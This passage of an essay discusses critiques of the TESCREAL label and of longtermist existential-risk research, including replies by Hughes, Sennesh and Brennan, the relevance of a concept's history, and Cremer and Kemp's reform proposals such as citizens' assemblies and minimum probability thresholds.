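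The idea of "inoculation", or admitting a project's flaws in advance to protect it from criticism, is the least convincing part of Gleiberman's account. People sometimes do this, but the charge is hard to disprove because transhumanists seem reckless if they ignore the dangers of AI and seem to be inoculating themselves if they discuss them. To tell whether their concern is sincere, we would have to look at what they do when safety conflicts with their other goals.

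#### Replies to the TESCREAL argument

Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied to an early version of the argument in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They say the argument resembles a conspiracy theory because it treats loosely connected movements as a single force. They also point to a long left-wing tradition of hoping that technology will free people from work, illness and death. Hughes has a personal interest because he wrote the strategy document that Gleiberman discusses, but his career also supports his point that a transhumanist can be a social democrat.

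The writer Ozy Brennan similarly argues in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) that the label hides important disagreements between the groups. For example, people given the label disagree about whether to speed AI up or slow it down, and someone who donates to buy mosquito nets may not care about either.

FARSIGHT reports that Sandberg admits he is probably one of the few people who fit every letter in the acronym. The bundle therefore describes some real people, but if only a few fit all of it, we cannot infer that someone believes in cosmism just because she is an effective altruist. Sandberg says we should look at "what people actually believe and do" rather than at the most extreme version of longtermism. This is good advice for judging individuals, but it is less helpful for explaining why several movements share donors, institutions and favourite books, which is what the idea of a bundle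 does best.

#### When should a concept's history count against it?

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and developed the statistical idea of correlation. Medical researchers still use correlation to study whether smoking causes cancer. They can check that it works without sharing Galton's views about who should have children. "Dysgenic" is different, because the objectionable view is part of what the word means.

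A concept's history therefore matters most when its founders' values still determine how we apply it. By this test, "human extinction" is like "correlation", since a transhumanist and a Catholic can both use it to mean that no people are left. "Permanent stagnation" is closer to "dysgenic", because it counts a contented society as a failure for never reaching the level of technology that transhumanists hoped for. The term is not offensive in the same way, but we cannot remove the founders' goal without changing which cases it covers.

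History can also matter if it affects whom we trust. If a charity's leaders privately wanted to build posthumans but told donors they only wanted to prevent pandemics, the donors would have reason to feel deceived, even if the pandemic work were excellent. Bostrom, at least, discussed posthumanity openly in the paper that introduced the concept of existential risk.

The origins of a view do not determine whether it is correct. Torres told FARSIGHT that a Christian upbringing first led to an interest in the end of the world, that Ray Kurzweil's predictions later filled the gap left by religion, and that longtermism came to seem just as dependent on faith. This history is no reason to dismiss Torres's objections to Bostrom's wording as the bitterness of a former believer, because they are good or bad whatever led Torres to make them. Longtermists' arguments should also be judged on their merits.

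### Proposed reforms

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions, and to separate the risks that threaten humanity on many views from those that matter only on a particular idea of our potential. Researchers could do this by reporting results under several definitions, as economists do with poverty.

Suppose a government is considering two programmes, and researchers have estimated how each would change the chance of extinction and the chance of a contented but stagnant society this century. The figures below are invented.

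| Programme | Extinction | Contented stagnation | Total if only extinction counts | Total under Bostrom's classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better defences against pandemics | −1 point | No change | −1 point | −1 point |
| Permanent ban on a group of technologies | −1.5 points | +3 points | −1.5 points | +1.5 points |

The pandemic programme is worth doing under either definition, so the government can go ahead with it without a debate about posthumans. The case for the ban depends on which definition is used, so more research on viruses will not settle it. Ministers need to find out what people think of a future without the banned technologies.

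Researchers can make this change themselves at little cost. It would not remove every hidden judgement, because somebody still has to choose which outcomes to list. For example, someone who cares about the survival of small languages might want a column for that too.

#### Setting a minimum probability

Cremer and Kemp also suggest that researchers could ignore dangers that are too improbable or speculative. This would stop a tiny chance of losing an enormous future from overriding everything else. It would also make it harder for donors to direct money towards whichever disaster they find most exciting.

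Many small dangers can add up to a large one. If researchers ignored every danger with a probability below one in a million, and there were 10,000 separate dangers each with half that probability, they would miss a total risk of about 0.5%. That is ten times the upper end of the best guess for the risk of natural extinction in a century. A minimum probability can help researchers decide what to study first, but they should apply it to groups of similar dangers as well as to each one separately.

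#### Citizens' assemblies

The most ambitious proposal would put the field's policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens, who would hear evidence, discuss it and vote. Cremer and Kemp want recommendations to wait until a wider group of citizens approves them, because those citizens will bear the risk.

In 2019 and 2020, the French government held a citizens' assembly on climate change. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, produced 149 proposals, including a law against severe destruction of the environment. Parliament adopted many of them only in a weaker form. In 2021, a privately organised Global Assembly chose 100 people from around the world to discuss the climate before a United Nations summit, but no government had to follow its advice. These examples show that ordinary people can discuss a complicated danger sensibly, but that an assembly without power may change very little.

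An assembly on existential risk would have a harder task, because its members would have to consider events that have never happened and futures that may be billions of years away. The organisers could influence the outcome by choosing the experts, much as Schubert and colleagues changed people's answers by describing a wonderful future. Inviting speakers who disagree, such as a transhumanist, a Thomist and someone who thinks we owe more to people who are poor today, could reduce this influence.

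Waiting for an assembly before doing anything would also be impractical. Nobody expects a charity to hold a global vote before it pays for a vaccine. Approval seems most important for coercive or irreversible measures, such as worldwide surveillance. For smaller projects, it may be enough that researchers publish their reasons and elected governments can stop the work.

Such an assembly would still be a useful test of both sides' claims. Bostrom thinks it plausible that most of the world's population would favour reducing existential risk after reasonable deliberation. Cremer and Kemp suspect that citizens would reject the techno-utopian version of that goal. Both could be right, since the assembly might vote for better protection against pandemics but refuse to count a peaceful life on Earth as a disaster.

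#### Representing future people

Some governments consider the future without adopting longtermism. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, and FARSIGHT reports that the law that created the post advises public bodies to think about effects over 25 years. This is very short compared with a billion years, but it is long enough to matter for schools, flood defences and forests, and voters can judge many of the results within their lifetimes.

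Torres supports much of this work and says we can think long-term without wanting to fill space with digital beings. Sandberg wants to keep the future open because we do not know what lives future people will want. The two disagree sharply about longtermism, but both could support an official who asks whether a new law would leave our grandchildren with fewer choices.

#### A more varied field

Cremer and Kemp want the field to include researchers with different backgrounds, beliefs and academic training. They say that analytic moral philosophers dominate its highest levels, although the subject also needs engineers, historians and disaster experts. Different training would probably help researchers notice different dangers. A food supply expert, for instance, may see that a fairly small volcanic eruption could cause a famine if it closed a few important ports.

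Jehn and colleagues found lopsided authorship in 2025, which suggests that progress has been limited. But their count cannot show how researchers' values have changed, since a field could recruit people from every continent who share the same values, such as a desire to settle the galaxy. Journals and institutes could learn more by surveying researchers anonymously about their moral views and publishing the results.

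Other recent work has started to follow parts of the critics' advice. Forethought's 2026 paper on maxipok states its assumptions about value explicitly and examines what happens if they are wrong. It still evaluates policies by the expected value of the long-term future, so it will not satisfy someone who rejects that approach. In surveys published the same year, Coleman and colleagues asked ordinary people in the United States and China how much priority extinction should have. Most participants had probably formed their opinions in a few minutes, while Cremer and Kemp want to know what people would think after hearing the arguments and discussing them with one another.
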